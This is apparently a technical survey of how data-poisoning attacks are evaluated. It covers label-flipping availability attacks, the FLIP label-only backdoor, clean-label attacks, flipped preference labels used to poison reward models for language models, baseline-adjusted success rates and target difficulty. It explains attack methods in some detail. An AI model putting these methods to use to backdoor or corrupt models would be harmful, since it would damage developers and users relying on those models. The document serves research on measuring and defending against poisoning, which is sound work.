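El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, used this formula to build an availability attack. In their setting, several workers send training examples to a server, which averages the gradients and updates the model. One worker is malicious but can only flip labels in its own share of the data. The "gradient attacks" in the title are by a stronger attacker, who can send the server any gradient.

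Let $\Delta$ be the direction in which honest training would move the parameters. For each example under its control, the malicious worker calculates the inner product

$$s_i=\langle\Delta,x_i\rangle ,$$

which is positive if $x_i$ points roughly the same way as $\Delta$ and negative if it points the other way. The labels affect progress along $\Delta$ only through the sum of $y_i s_i$. To make that sum as small as possible, the worker wants label 1 on examples with a negative $s_i$ and label 0 on those with a positive one. If the budget does not cover every useful flip, the worker starts with the examples where $s_i$ is furthest from zero. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that this is the most harmful choice for a single training step. A different sequence of flips might do more harm over the whole of training, and they leave the search for it to future work.

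In experiments with two classes of images, flipping 0.1% of the labels at each step reduced accuracy by about 6%. A budget of up to 25% reduced the model to random guessing. Accuracy also depended on how much data the attacker could choose from. An attacker can flip 10% of all labels by controlling 10% of the data and flipping every label in it, or by controlling half of the data and flipping a fifth of its labels. For the same number of flips, access to more data generally did more damage, because it gave the attacker more harmful flips to choose from.

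These results assume an exceptionally well-informed attacker, who sees the model's parameters at every step and then chooses new flips. The 0.1% budget also applies to each step separately, so over 200 steps the attacker could flip up to 20% of the labels at least once by choosing different examples each time. A crowd worker submits labels only once, before training starts. The 6% is therefore not comparable with the losses from random flips in a fixed dataset.

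A later version of the paper directly compares the chosen flips with random ones. On the ten-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, the chosen flips generally reduced accuracy more than the same number of random flips. They also worked on a small neural network, although the proof covers only models of the logistic-regression type. When the server used averaging rules that resist extreme values, the flips did nearly as much damage as an established gradient attack with the same share of corruption. Changing only the labels may have helped here, because a flipped label produces a gradient of ordinary size.

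Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi, in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, gave the attacker control of the inputs too. They worked backwards from a harmful gradient to training examples that would produce it, and reduced neural networks to chance-level accuracy. Like the label attack, theirs recalculated the poison at every step. But their main result is for neural networks and the label attack's is for logistic regression, so comparing the two does not show how much controlling the inputs strengthens an attack.

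### Optimised inputs against flipped labels in 2018

In 2018, Koh and colleagues compared label-only attacks with attacks that also alter the inputs, using linear classifiers. The attacker could add 3% poisoned data, and the defender removed the most anomalous-looking 5% of each class before training. Flipping labels raised the test error by only about 2 percentage points. When the attacker also optimised the inputs, the error rose by 21 points on a spam dataset and 17 on a film-review dataset.

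The flipping attack in this comparison was not purely label-only. Koh and colleagues let the attacker copy test examples into the training data with wrong labels, whereas a label-only attacker can only relabel existing training examples. Using the test examples presumably helped the attacker, which makes the small effect more striking. But relabelling would also have removed a correct example for each wrong one it created.

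Two of the three stronger attacks also used flipped labels to find a bad model to aim for. Koh and colleagues trained classifiers on the clean data plus repeated copies of test examples with flipped labels. This gave them "decoy" parameters, which made many mistakes on the test set but still fitted the clean training data fairly well. They then searched for a small number of poisoned points that would lead the victim's training towards the decoy while passing the defender's filters. For a linear classifier with two classes, two distinct points, each repeated many times, are enough. The fastest version took 27 seconds to find poison that raised the spam filter's error to 17%.

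A short calculation shows why optimised inputs can do so much more. Imagine a learner that simply picks the classifier with the fewest mistakes on its training set, and an attacker who adds $m$ poisoned examples to $n$ clean ones. The classifier that is best on the clean data makes at most $m$ extra mistakes on the combined set. The learner's choice makes no more mistakes in total than that, so

$$\text{extra error on the clean examples}\le \frac{m}{n}.$$

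With 3% poison, the limit is 3 percentage points. (If the attacker relabels $m$ existing examples, the limit is $2m/n$, because each flip can hide one true mistake and also count one correct answer as a mistake.) The 2-point increase from flipped labels is within the limit, but the 21-point increase from optimised inputs is seven times the limit. This is possible because real linear classifiers don't minimise the number of mistakes directly, but a substitute that is easier to optimise. Under this substitute, one example that fits badly can outweigh many that fit well, and an attacker who designs inputs can exploit this.

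Koh and colleagues concluded that control of the inputs "seems to be necessary" for high-leverage attacks on filtered data. Their evidence supports this for the linear models and filters they tested. It is weaker evidence about current image classifiers or language models, because their methods assume that training finds the best possible parameters, which holds for the linear models but not for deep networks.

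### Relabelling whatever resembles the target

For an attacker with a single target, flipped labels are a much more direct tool. Let the target be $x_t$, and suppose the attacker changes the label of one training input $x_i$ from 1 to 0. In logistic regression, the next training step then lowers the model's score for the target by an extra

$$\frac{\eta}{N}\,\langle x_i,x_t\rangle ,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The most effective flips are therefore on the training inputs with the largest inner products with the target, which are usually the ones that look most like it. Much the same applies to the last layer of a deep network, with the network's internal features in place of the raw pixels.

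A label-only attacker who wants one photograph of a truck classified as a deer would relabel the most similar trucks in the training set as "deer". A clean-label attacker might adjust the pixels of a deer photograph until its features resemble those of the target truck. In both cases, the network trains on an example with truck-like features and the label "deer", but relabelling needs no optimisation.

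Jha and colleagues note that an attacker can easily achieve this kind of misclassification by changing only labels. This is probably why researchers rarely publish success rates for label-only attacks that do this. Researchers who work on clean-label attacks study what an attacker can do without access to the labels, so their experiments exclude relabelling. For instance, the four attacks that Schwarzschild and colleagues tested on a common benchmark all keep labels that look correct.

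A success rate for relabelling would still be useful for comparison. Suppose 50 relabelled lookalikes worked on 95% of targets, and 50 altered images worked on 60% of the same targets (both figures are invented). The 35-point gap would measure how much success the attacker gives up by keeping the labels plausible. The experiment would need to use the same targets and victim training for both attacks. It should also check accuracy on other trucks, because mislabelling a group of similar trucks may cause errors well beyond the target.

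### How FLIP chooses labels for a backdoor

Backdoors look like the hardest case for a label-only attacker. Conventional attacks work because the network sees the trigger next to the target label many times, and in a label-only attack no training image contains the trigger. Jha and colleagues' method, FLIP, gets round this by choosing labels that make training on clean images follow nearly the same path as training on patched ones. It has three steps:

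1. The attacker trains "expert" models with a conventional backdoor. For CIFAR-10, this means adding 5,000 truck images that carry the trigger and the label "deer". The attacker saves the experts' parameters and training batches along the way.
2. The attacker replaces the patched images in those batches with their clean versions and looks for labels that would have had the same effect on the parameters. At this stage the labels are "soft", meaning that they can divide their weight between several classes.
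3. The attacker ranks the images by how strongly the soft label prefers a wrong class to the right one, and changes the labels of the top $m$ to the preferred wrong class.

In the second step, FLIP starts from saved parameters $\theta_k$ and compares two possible training steps. The expert's step on patched images leads to $\theta_{k+1}$, and a step on clean images with the new labels leads to $\phi_{k+1}$. The attacker adjusts the labels to reduce

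$$\frac{\lVert\theta_{k+1}-\phi_{k+1}\rVert^2}{\lVert\theta_{k+1}-\theta_k\rVert^2}.$$

This is the squared distance between the two end points, relative to the size of the expert's step. If it were zero at every step, training on the clean images would produce the same model as training on the patched ones. In practice the match is imperfect, and rounding to ordinary labels makes it worse, but enough of the backdoor survives for the attack to work.

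Jha and colleagues found that flipping the labels of trucks whose pixels most closely matched the trigger pattern worked about as well as flipping those of random trucks. Both methods needed roughly ten times as many flips as FLIP. FLIP seems to work by choosing combinations of images whose wrong labels together produce a gradient like that of the patched images. It also flips images other than trucks and uses labels other than "deer". In a set of 1,500 flips that Dey and Islam examined, 1,297 were on trucks and 1,209 had "deer" as the new label.

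With 1,000 changed labels, or 2% of CIFAR-10, the victim's model classified 99.4% of truck images with the wave-pattern trigger as deer. Clean accuracy fell 1.7 points, from 92.38% to 90.68%, although the paper's summary gives 1.8. Choosing the labels took 50 expert models and 25 runs of the label search.

SoftFLIP, a variant for knowledge distillation, skips the rounding and gives the victim the soft labels. It has a better trade-off between success and clean accuracy than FLIP. But it can shift the label of every image slightly, so counting changed labels does not measure its budget. Jha and colleagues instead report how far each label moves from the correct answer, which cannot be converted into a figure like "2% of labels".

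### What the reproduction confirmed

Dey and Islam reproduced FLIP at the larger budget of 1,500 labels, or 3%. These are their results for attacks on truck images, in per cent, beside the original ones:

| Trigger | Original clean accuracy / success | Reproduced clean accuracy / success |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wave pattern | 89.87 / 99.8 | 89.47 / 99.73 |
| Corner patches | 89.91 / 99.9 | 89.94 / 32.4 |

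The wave-pattern result holds up very well, and the reproduced success rate varied little over three training runs. The corner-patch tests used different triggers, and that result appears not to have been reproduced. Jha and colleagues put a patch in all four corners, while Dey and Islam put one in a single corner. Dey and Islam's figure also comes from only one training run. They say the comparison is not like-for-like and draw no conclusions about defences from it.

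The matching clean accuracies suggest that training went as intended, so the weaker trigger is the most likely cause of the lower success rate. A patch in one corner changes nine pixels, while patches in all four corners change 36. Repeating the test with all four patches would show whether the trigger explains the gap. Until then, the 32.4% result is weak evidence about whether the original 99.9% was right.

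For the wave pattern, Dey and Islam used the labels that Jha and colleagues had released, so their result confirms that those labels work, but not that the method would find equally good ones again. Their results for three other pairs of classes are better evidence for the method, because they generated new labels for these with the same procedure. The attack succeeded on 99.4% of triggered images for cars labelled as trucks, 94.7% for dogs labelled as cats and 94.4% for cats labelled as dogs. They also tested several ways of finding and deleting the flipped labels, with mixed success.

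### Lost accuracy cannot be ranked against a success rate

Most published comparisons of "label flipping" with "backdoors" involve two different goals. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* is a clear example because it keeps so much else the same. It used the same datasets, classifiers and poisoning rates for both attacks. In one, it flipped random labels. In the other, it added a white square of three by three pixels to random images and relabelled them as class 0. At a poisoning rate of 20%, the results were:

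| Dataset and classifier | Accuracy lost to label flips | Accuracy lost to the backdoor | Backdoor success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 7.05 points | 0.25 points | 98.8% |
| MNIST, linear support vector machine | 4.95 points | 1.15 points | 99.6% |
| MNIST, random forest | 0.75 points | 0.50 points | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 5.00 points | 0.95 points | 98.7% |
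| Fashion-MNIST, linear support vector machine | 6.00 points | 3.30 points | 99.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 0.20 points | 0.10 points | 100% |

The paper concludes that the backdoor was "the more dangerous attack", but the label flips' 7-point loss of accuracy and the backdoor's 98.8% success rate are not on the same scale. The random label flips have no success rate because they have no trigger and no target class. Lost accuracy is reported for both attacks, and by that measure the label flips did more harm in every row, as one would expect from the attacks' different goals.

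Whether a hidden backdoor is worse than a visible loss of accuracy depends on the consequences. Someone may reasonably consider the backdoor worse, but the loss of accuracy could be worse for a system that must work reliably and that no attacker can show a trigger to. The experiment also compares the weakest form of label flipping, in which the attacker doesn't choose which examples to mislabel, with a backdoor designed for its purpose.

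A test of how much attackers gain from controlling the inputs would give label-only and input-altering attackers the same goal. On these datasets, it could compare a FLIP-style backdoor with the white-square backdoor, scoring both by success rate and clean accuracy. For availability attacks, it could compare chosen label flips with optimised inputs, scoring both by lost accuracy.

### Flipped preferences in language-model training

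Language models also train on preference labels, which record which of two answers to the same prompt a person or another model judged better. An attacker who switches the label without changing the prompt or the answers is poisoning only the label.

Developers often use these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score $r$. In the standard formula, the probability that people prefer A to B is

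$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} .$$

Suppose everyone would really prefer A, and the attacker flips a share $q$ of such comparisons. The best fit to the poisoned data is then

$$r_A-r_B=\ln\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

With 1% of the comparisons flipped, the difference in score is about 4.6, and with 10% it is 2.2. At 50% it disappears, and beyond that the reward model prefers the worse answer. Where the flips fall therefore matters a great deal. Imagine 50,000 comparisons, of which 500 concern one company's products. If the attacker flips 300 of those 500, the preference on that topic reverses, although only 0.6% of all the labels are wrong. The same 300 flips scattered at random would have little effect. (A real reward model also generalises between topics, so the attacker might need more flips than this calculation suggests.)

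An attacker who writes training documents has more freedom than one who can only flip preference labels. Flipping a label only changes which existing answer is preferred, so it can't promote a malicious command that neither answer contains. A backdoor is harder still, because the attacker needs prompts that already contain the trigger phrase, or a version of FLIP that works on text. Adding the phrase to the prompts would make it an input-altering attack.

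Success rates for flipped preferences can also refer to two different models. The rate can be the share of test comparisons that the reward model ranks the attacker's way, or the share of a language model's answers that contain the attacker's preferred content after it has trained on those rewards. The first can be high while the second is low, for example if the language model rarely produces the answers the attacker wants to reward during training.

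### Which comparisons are like for like?

A fair test would keep the goal, the victim's training and the number of poisoned examples the same, and vary only what the attacker can alter. For availability attacks, the 2018 experiment by Koh and colleagues comes closest. It suggests that, in linear classifiers with filtered data, optimising the inputs as well as the labels produced roughly ten times as much extra error as changing the labels alone.

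Jha and colleagues' paper allows a rough comparison for backdoors, though the budgets are unequal. In a distillation experiment, they trained a teacher with a conventional backdoor, apparently on a ResNet-18 network with the wave pattern. The attack had a success rate of 99.9%, and the teacher's clean accuracy was 93.91%. On the same type of network, FLIP with 1,500 flipped labels had a success rate of 82.4% and a clean accuracy of 92.17%. If the teacher used the same recipe as the experts, it trained on 5,000 patched images, more than three times as many poisoned examples as FLIP used. This larger budget may explain the higher success rate.

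The difference in clean accuracy is harder to explain that way. An unpoisoned ResNet-18 scored 94.09%, so the conventional attack lost about 0.2 points and FLIP lost 1.9, despite using fewer poisoned examples. A likely reason is that FLIP trains the network on ordinary trucks labelled "deer", while the conventional attack gives that false label only to trucks with the patch. Label-only backdoors can match the success rates of conventional ones with a suitable trigger and network, as the 99.4% on the smaller ResNet-32 shows, but they seem to reduce clean accuracy more.

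## How much of the rate comes from the choice of target and from ordinary errors?

A model trained on correct labels still makes mistakes, and some of them are the ones an attacker wants. An attack success rate counts these along with the mistakes the poison caused. The rate also depends on which inputs and labels the researchers chose to attack, and for single-target attacks this choice can double the rate.

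### Dogs that look like cats without any poison

The baseline rate is how often the attacker's desired output appears in a model trained on unpoisoned data. Dey and Islam measured it for two of the class pairs on which they tested FLIP, the label-only backdoor. They trained the same network on correct labels and tested it on images with the trigger. It classified 0.1% of the trucks as deer and 6.1% of the dogs as cats. The table compares these rates with the success rates after FLIP had changed 3% of the labels.

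| Attack | Success rate | Baseline rate | Difference | Success among the remaining inputs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Trucks to deer | 99.7% | 0.1% | 99.6 points | 99.7% |
| Dogs to cats | 94.7% | 6.1% | 88.6 points | 94.3% |

Subtracting the baseline widens the gap between the two attacks from 5 points to 11, but this is an effect of the arithmetic. A perfect attack would score 99.9 points on trucks and only 93.9 on dogs, because the unpoisoned model has already "used up" 6.1% of the dogs. The last column avoids this ceiling by leaving those dogs out. If $b$ is the baseline rate, it is

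$$\frac{\mathrm{ASR}-b}{1-b},$$

which assumes that the dogs an unpoisoned model calls cats are still "cats" after the attack. By this measure the gap is about 5 points again.

Baselines matter much more for weak attacks. Suppose one attack makes a model classify 8% of triggered dogs as "cat" and another makes it classify 5% of triggered trucks as "deer" (both figures are invented). The attack on dogs has the higher rate, but it adds only 1.9 points to its baseline, while the attack on trucks adds 4.9. With 1,000 test images per class, the baseline and the attack rate for dogs each have a standard error of nearly a point, so the 1.9-point difference could easily be chance. Even a defence that removed the backdoor completely would leave a measured success rate of about 6% on dogs, because that is the baseline.

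Papers should therefore print the baseline beside the success rate, not just the difference between them. Readers can calculate everything in the table from the success rate of 94.7% and the baseline of 6.1%. But the difference of 88.6 points would be the same for an attack that works on 88.7% of trucks with a baseline of 0.1%.

### Which baseline to subtract

Dey and Islam tested an unpoisoned model on triggered images, so their baseline includes any confusion that the trigger itself causes. A baseline from ordinary images would exclude that confusion, which matters when the trigger is a patch that covers part of an animal's face.

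Another option is to test the poisoned model without the trigger and subtract the result. The difference measures what the trigger does, but it leaves out some of the poison's effect. In the attack on dogs, 1,416 of the 1,500 changed labels were on dogs, and 1,499 of the new labels were "cat". The poisoned model therefore probably calls more ordinary dogs cats, and subtracting those errors would hide damage that the attacker caused. Corallo and colleagues count only inputs that the backdoored model gets right without the trigger, which has a similar drawback.

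For language models, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, built the subtraction into their definition of success. They poisoned 3% of a set of human preference comparisons. In each poisoned comparison, they added "What do you think?" to the prompt and edited the preferred answer so that it mentioned a target such as Tesla. Their score is

$$\mathrm{AS}=f_{\text{trigger}}-f_{\text{clean}},$$

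where $f_{\text{trigger}}$ is how often the poisoned model mentions the target when the trigger is present, and $f_{\text{clean}}$ is how often a model trained on clean data mentions it. The subtraction is sensible here, because a model might bring up immigration in many answers without any poisoning. But the score is no longer a share of trials, and its highest possible value depends on the target.

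### The same budget spent on random noise

An unpoisoned model shows what happens without an attack. It does not show how much of the attack's effect comes from careful design and how much from disturbing the model at all. For that, researchers can spend the same budget at random. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, did this for models that detect malicious network traffic from tables of measurements. In the relevant experiment, the attacker alters the row that the model has to classify, so it is not data poisoning, but the control works the same way. They define

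$$\text{gap}=\text{evasion rate}-\text{random-noise rate},$$

where the evasion rate is the share of correctly classified rows whose prediction changes after an optimised alteration, and the random-noise rate is the share that changes after random alterations of the same maximum size.

For TabICL, a model that learns from labelled rows supplied with each query, the gap between the evasion rate and the random-noise rate on one dataset was 35.1 points with the smallest budget and 0.6 points with the largest. The evasion rate was high at the largest budget, but random noise fooled the model almost as often. Someone who saw only the evasion rate would credit the attack's design with a result that came mostly from the model's general fragility. A gap near zero does not show that the optimisation failed, because if noise already changes nearly every prediction, even the best possible attack can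 add little. The same ceiling distorts the subtraction for dogs.

In data poisoning, the equivalent control is to make as many random changes to the training data as the attack makes, as in the comparisons of random and chosen label flips. This control complements the unpoisoned baseline.

The control also has to use the same kind of model. In their backdoor experiments, Nassiri and colleagues poisoned the labelled rows that TabICL and a similar model, TabPFN-2.5, learn from. With 10 poisoned rows out of 2,000, the attack succeeded 99.7% of the time on TabICL and 95.9% on TabPFN-2.5. Its success rate on XGBoost, a conventional method trained on clean rows, was 0% throughout. But the trigger sets some measurements to ten standard deviations above the mean, and models may react differently to such extreme values, so XGBoost's 0% doesn't establish the baseline for TabPFN-2.5. The direct control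 is TabPFN-2.5 with no poisoned rows, which their experiments also include.

### One average, very different targets

Even after subtracting the baseline, Fu and colleagues' scores vary enormously with the target. These are three of the 22 models they tested, with scores in percentage points:

| Model | Tesla | Trump | Starbucks | Immigration | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2-7b | 4.3 | 95.9 | 94.9 | 72.4 | 66.9 |
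| Qwen-1.5-4b | 58.9 | 7.3 | 32.8 | 48.1 | 36.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7b | 3.8 | 1.7 | 77.7 | 40.9 | 31.0 |

Researchers who tested only Tesla would conclude that Llama-2-7b resists the attack and Qwen-1.5-4b does not, but if they tested only Trump they would conclude the opposite. Ranking the models by their averages relies on just four targets, so another four could easily produce a different ranking.

In image classifiers, the success rate also depends on which classes are chosen. *MetaPoison* (2020) tested all 100 combinations of target class and attacker's class in CIFAR-10, while earlier papers had often used one or two fixed pairs. Truck images were the hardest to get misclassified and frog images the easiest. Ten of the combinations paired a class with itself, so their high success rates only mean that the network classified the images correctly.

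Success rates vary between target images even within one class. Xu and colleagues attacked images of planes using gradient matching, the method from *Witches' Brew*, which alters training images so that training on them moves the network in the same direction as training on the target with the wrong label would. The attack succeeded 78.9% of the time on average, but it always worked on many pairs of image and label and usually failed on others.

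### Predicting which images are easy to poison

To predict a target's difficulty without running an attack, Xu and colleagues trained 100 networks on clean data and recorded each network's prediction for every test image after each of 40 passes through the data. The *ergodic prediction accuracy* (EPA) of an image $x$ with correct label $y$ is the share of these predictions that were right:

$$\mathrm{EPA}(x)=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f_{m,n}(x)=y\big],$$

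where $M=100$ is the number of networks, $N=40$ the number of passes, and $f_{m,n}$ is network $m$ after pass $n$. If the network's answer for an image keeps changing during ordinary training, the image probably lies close to the boundary between two classes, so a small push from the poison should be enough to move it across.

They then took the 50 test images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest from each class of 1,000, roughly the steadiest and least steady 5%. They attacked each of these images towards each of the nine wrong labels, with eight training runs per attack. The low-EPA images were easier to poison in every class. For planes, the success rate was 93.8% on the low-EPA images and 47.3% on the high-EPA images.

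Some of this difference could be ordinary error. One of Xu and colleagues' example pictures, a car, has an EPA of 0.03, which means that clean networks misclassified it 97% of the time. An attacker who wants that car misclassified may not need any poison. The same is true of the 1,135 pairs, out of 9,000, in which the clean model already gave the attacker's label. (This count must combine several clean models, because one model can give only one label to each of the 1,000 images.) Xu and colleagues removed these pairs when they compared the attacker's labels, but they do not report removing them from the comparison by EPA.

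The effect on that comparison is probably small. Nearly all of the 1,135 pairs must involve low-EPA images, where they would make up about a quarter of the 4,500 pairs. If a quarter of the low-EPA plane pairs were automatic successes, the rate on the others would be

$$\frac{0.938-0.25}{0.75}\approx 0.92,$$

which is still almost twice the 47.3% for high-EPA images.

Two further experiments avoid the problem. In one, Xu and colleagues tried to get planes classified as birds, and chose low-EPA images that the clean model still classified correctly with a final confidence above 98%. The attack succeeded on 90.5% of these and on 46.8% of the high-EPA planes. In the other, they adapted a pre-trained network and used only images that were classified correctly at the end of every clean run. Feature collision succeeded on 28.4% of the low-EPA images and 1.2% of the high-EPA images. Bullseye polytope,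 which places the features of several poisoned images around those of the target, succeeded on 94.7% and 49.8%, respectively. Some inputs are therefore easy to poison even though the finished clean model classifies them correctly and confidently.

### Where the prediction fails

The comparison of the top and bottom 5% shows EPA at its most predictive. Xu and colleagues also drew 200 plane images at random and calculated the correlation between EPA and attack success, which would be $-1$ for a perfect straight-line relationship. It was $-0.51$ for bullseye polytope and $-0.14$ for gradient matching, where EPA accounts for about 2% of the variation in success between images.

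The two results are compatible. In the bird test, the images that were easy to poison had an average EPA of 0.925, and the hard ones averaged 0.996. If success falls sharply only near the top of the EPA scale, a straight line will fit it poorly. EPA can pick out a group of unusually hard targets, but it is a poor guide to how well a gradient-matching attack will do on an ordinary one.

How much EPA matters also depends on the budget. These are the success rates for pictures of dogs:

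| Poisoning rate | High EPA | Low EPA |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| 0.5% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| 0.25% | 58.8% | 95.0% |
| 0.1% | 26.3% | 66.2% |

At a 1% poisoning rate, the attack works on nearly every dog, so the choice of target hardly matters. At 0.25%, a study of steady dogs and a study of unsteady ones would report very different success rates. More poison does not always make up for a hard target. In a separate test on ten high-EPA images, increasing the poisoning rate from 1% to 5% raised the success rate only from 63.8% to 72.5%.

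The prediction failed on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. In three of four comparisons, the low-EPA images were harder to poison than the high-EPA ones. With gradient matching and one choice of label, the success rate was 25.0% for low-EPA images and 65.6% for high-EPA images. Xu and colleagues attribute the failure to underfitting. TinyImageNet has only 500 training images per class, so predictions during clean training are too erratic to be informative.

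The experiment was also very small. All the TinyImageNet rates are multiples of 1/32, which suggests four images per group with eight runs each. Given the spread between images, the 41-point difference has a standard error of nearly 30 points. These results do not show that steadiness has the opposite effect on larger datasets, but they are no reason to trust EPA there either.

EPA gives each image one score, whichever label the attacker wants. Xu and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, the *poisoning distance*. Starting from a clean model with parameters $\theta_0$, it is the smallest step $\eta$ for which a single training step towards the attacker's label $y^*$ produces that label:

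$$\delta=\min\{\eta>0 : f_{\theta_0-\eta g}(x)=y^*\},\qquad g=\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(f_{\theta_0}(x),y^*\big).$$

The average distance was shorter for the easiest label than for the hardest in eight of the ten classes, with horses the clearest exception. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found something similar for attacks on whole groups of people or objects in a dataset. A group's vulnerability correlated strongly with how little the loss had to rise above the clean model's for some model to misclassify the group.

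### Whose worst case?

Xu and colleagues recommend that evaluators rank the test set by EPA and report success on the hardest few per cent. They argue that security is about the worst case, and that averages over random targets overstate what attacks can do. This is good advice for comparing attack methods, because if two attacks both succeed on 95% of easy targets, only the hard ones can distinguish them. Ranking by EPA also avoids the bias of running the attack first and then picking the targets with the lowest success. The attack would have failed on some of those targets by chance, so it would look weaker than it is.

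The hardest target is the attacker's worst case, but an attacker who can choose will pick the easiest one, which is the defender's worst case. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018), which introduced feature collision, made this point early. Its attack succeeded on 53% of randomly chosen plane images, but on 70% of the 50 plane images that the network classified correctly with the least confidence.

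An attacker does not need many options. Suppose that any of three targets would do, and that each has a 58.7% chance of being one on which the attack always works, as in Xu and colleagues' experiment on planes. The chance that at least one of the three is such a target is

$$1-(1-0.587)^3\approx 0.93.$$

An attacker who can choose the target would still have to identify an easy one, but anyone with the clean training set can calculate EPA in advance. A low success rate on the hardest targets would give a defender little reassurance against such an attacker.

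Xu and colleagues also suggest that defenders give low-EPA inputs extra protection, such as manual inspection. The first version of their paper, *Not All Samples Are Equal* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), presented the measures mainly as a tool for defenders, and the recommendation to report the hardest targets came later. However, the model gets many of the lowest-EPA inputs wrong even without poisoning, so protecting them from it achieves little. The most useful figure for a defender is therefore the success rate on the easiest targets among those that the clean model classifies correctly.

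Adding hard targets to a test set lowers the average success rate of a poisoning attack without making any of the easy targets safer. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) describes a close parallel in privacy research, a hypothetical "defence" that reveals whether one particular person's record was in the training data but protects everybody else's. Averaged over a large dataset, this defence looks almost perfectly private, and adding more protected records makes it look better still without helping the exposed person.

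### Counting flips for each target

Studies of label poisoning can fix the attacker's budget and measure how often the attack succeeds. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, instead fix the target and look for the smallest number of labels an attacker would have to flip to get it misclassified. In one dataset of handwritten digits, flipping two labels among thousands of training examples was enough to make a linear classifier classify a particular 0 as a 4.

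Finding the exact minimum number of flips is computationally infeasible for large datasets, so the paper calculates a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound comes from splitting the training set into parts, finding the minimum for each part and adding the results. This sum can't exceed the true minimum, because any classifier that solves the whole problem also solves every part. The lower bound is more useful to a defender, who wants to know how little poison might be enough, while an attacker cares more about the upper bound, which is a number of flips that makes the wrong answer possible.

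This count can also include ordinary errors, because the definition requires a linear classifier that fits every label in the poisoned dataset. If no linear classifier fits the clean data perfectly, some of the "flips" are training examples that a linear classifier would have misclassified anyway. Repeating the calculation without the target would give a baseline. The count also doesn't guarantee that the target is safe from fewer flips, because a classifier trained in practice may not fit every label and may misclassify the target sooner.

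### When an average is the right number

Many attackers cannot choose an easy target. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who poisons the training data to get their own application approved. That applicant has only one possible target, which may be easy or hard. For a bank that does not know who might attempt such an attack, the average success rate over random targets is the right estimate of how likely it is to succeed. The same average is the right basis for estimating the total damage from many such attacks.

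However, the random targets must resemble the ones attackers would have. In this case, they should be applicants whom the unpoisoned model would reject. An average over all applicants would include people who would have gotten the loan anyway and count each of them as a successful attack.

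## Do published rates hold up in other datasets and training setups?

Many published rates do not hold up in other datasets and training setups. Even an average over well-chosen targets comes from one dataset, one network design and one way of training, and changing any of these can cut a success rate from 90% to below 10%. Schwarzschild and colleagues showed this in 2021 by running published attacks on image classifiers through the same tests. In studies from 2025 and 2026, some newer attacks were also fragile, though a few succeeded on almost every dataset.

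### Six attacks in their original settings

The 2021 benchmark covers six attacks, all intended to be clean-label:

- Feature collision gives the altered images nearly the same features as the target.
- Convex polytope surrounds the target's features with those of several altered images, so that the target is a weighted average of them.
- Bullseye polytope does the same but puts the target in the centre.
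- Witches' Brew, or gradient matching, imitates the training step that would make the network mislabel the target.
- The clean-label backdoor distorts images to make their content harder to learn from, then adds a patch for the network to rely on instead.
- The hidden-trigger backdoor gives images the features of patched pictures from another class, so the patch itself never appears in the training data.

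For four of these attacks, Schwarzschild and colleagues first recreated a test from the original paper. All four tests used CIFAR-10, but with randomly chosen targets and 100 trials each.

| Attack | Poisoned images | Largest change to a colour value (out of 255) | Victim | Success |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Feature collision | 50 | No fixed limit | Variant of AlexNet, an older network, with all layers retrained | 92% |
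| Convex polytope | 5 | 25.5 | ResNet-18, last layer retrained on 500 images | 88% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 500 | 16 | Narrow ResNet, trained from scratch | 86% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 800 | 16 | Another AlexNet variant, last layer retrained | 69% |

### One change at a time

They then changed one part of each test and left the rest alone. These are the success rates in per cent, with standard errors of up to 5 points:

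| Change | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| Image augmentation and the SGD optimiser | 51 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4 | 88 | 80 | 18 |
| Colour values may change by at most 8 | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
| Network pre-trained on different data | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
| Attacker does not know the victim's network | 4 | 16 | 86 | 2 |
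| Target image mirrored | 7 | 40 | – | – |

Two of the rates stay the same because the original test already met the condition. Convex polytope was already tested on a ResNet-18 victim, and the clean-label backdoor on a network other than the one the attacker used. Otherwise, the changes that lower the success rate differ from attack to attack. The tighter limit on colour changes makes feature collision and the clean-label backdoor ineffective but lowers convex polytope's rate by only 8 points.

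Three of the attacks target pre-trained networks, but in the original tests the victim retrained the network on images already used to train it. To avoid this, Schwarzschild and colleagues used networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, for the pre-training row. Three attacks became much weaker, while convex polytope succeeded every time.

**Augmentation and the optimiser.** Augmentation means randomly flipping and cropping the training images, so that the network rarely sees the same pixels twice. SGD and Adam are two methods for updating a network's parameters. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that networks trained with SGD are much harder to poison, but their results do not isolate its effect. Feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 42% with augmentation and Adam, and to 51% with augmentation and SGD, so most of the fall must come from augmentation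 or from the rescaling of pixel values that they introduced with it. For convex polytope, switching from Adam to SGD lowered the rate further, from 37% to 12% (the paper's main text gives 19.09% instead of 12%). Both backdoor tests used SGD from the start.

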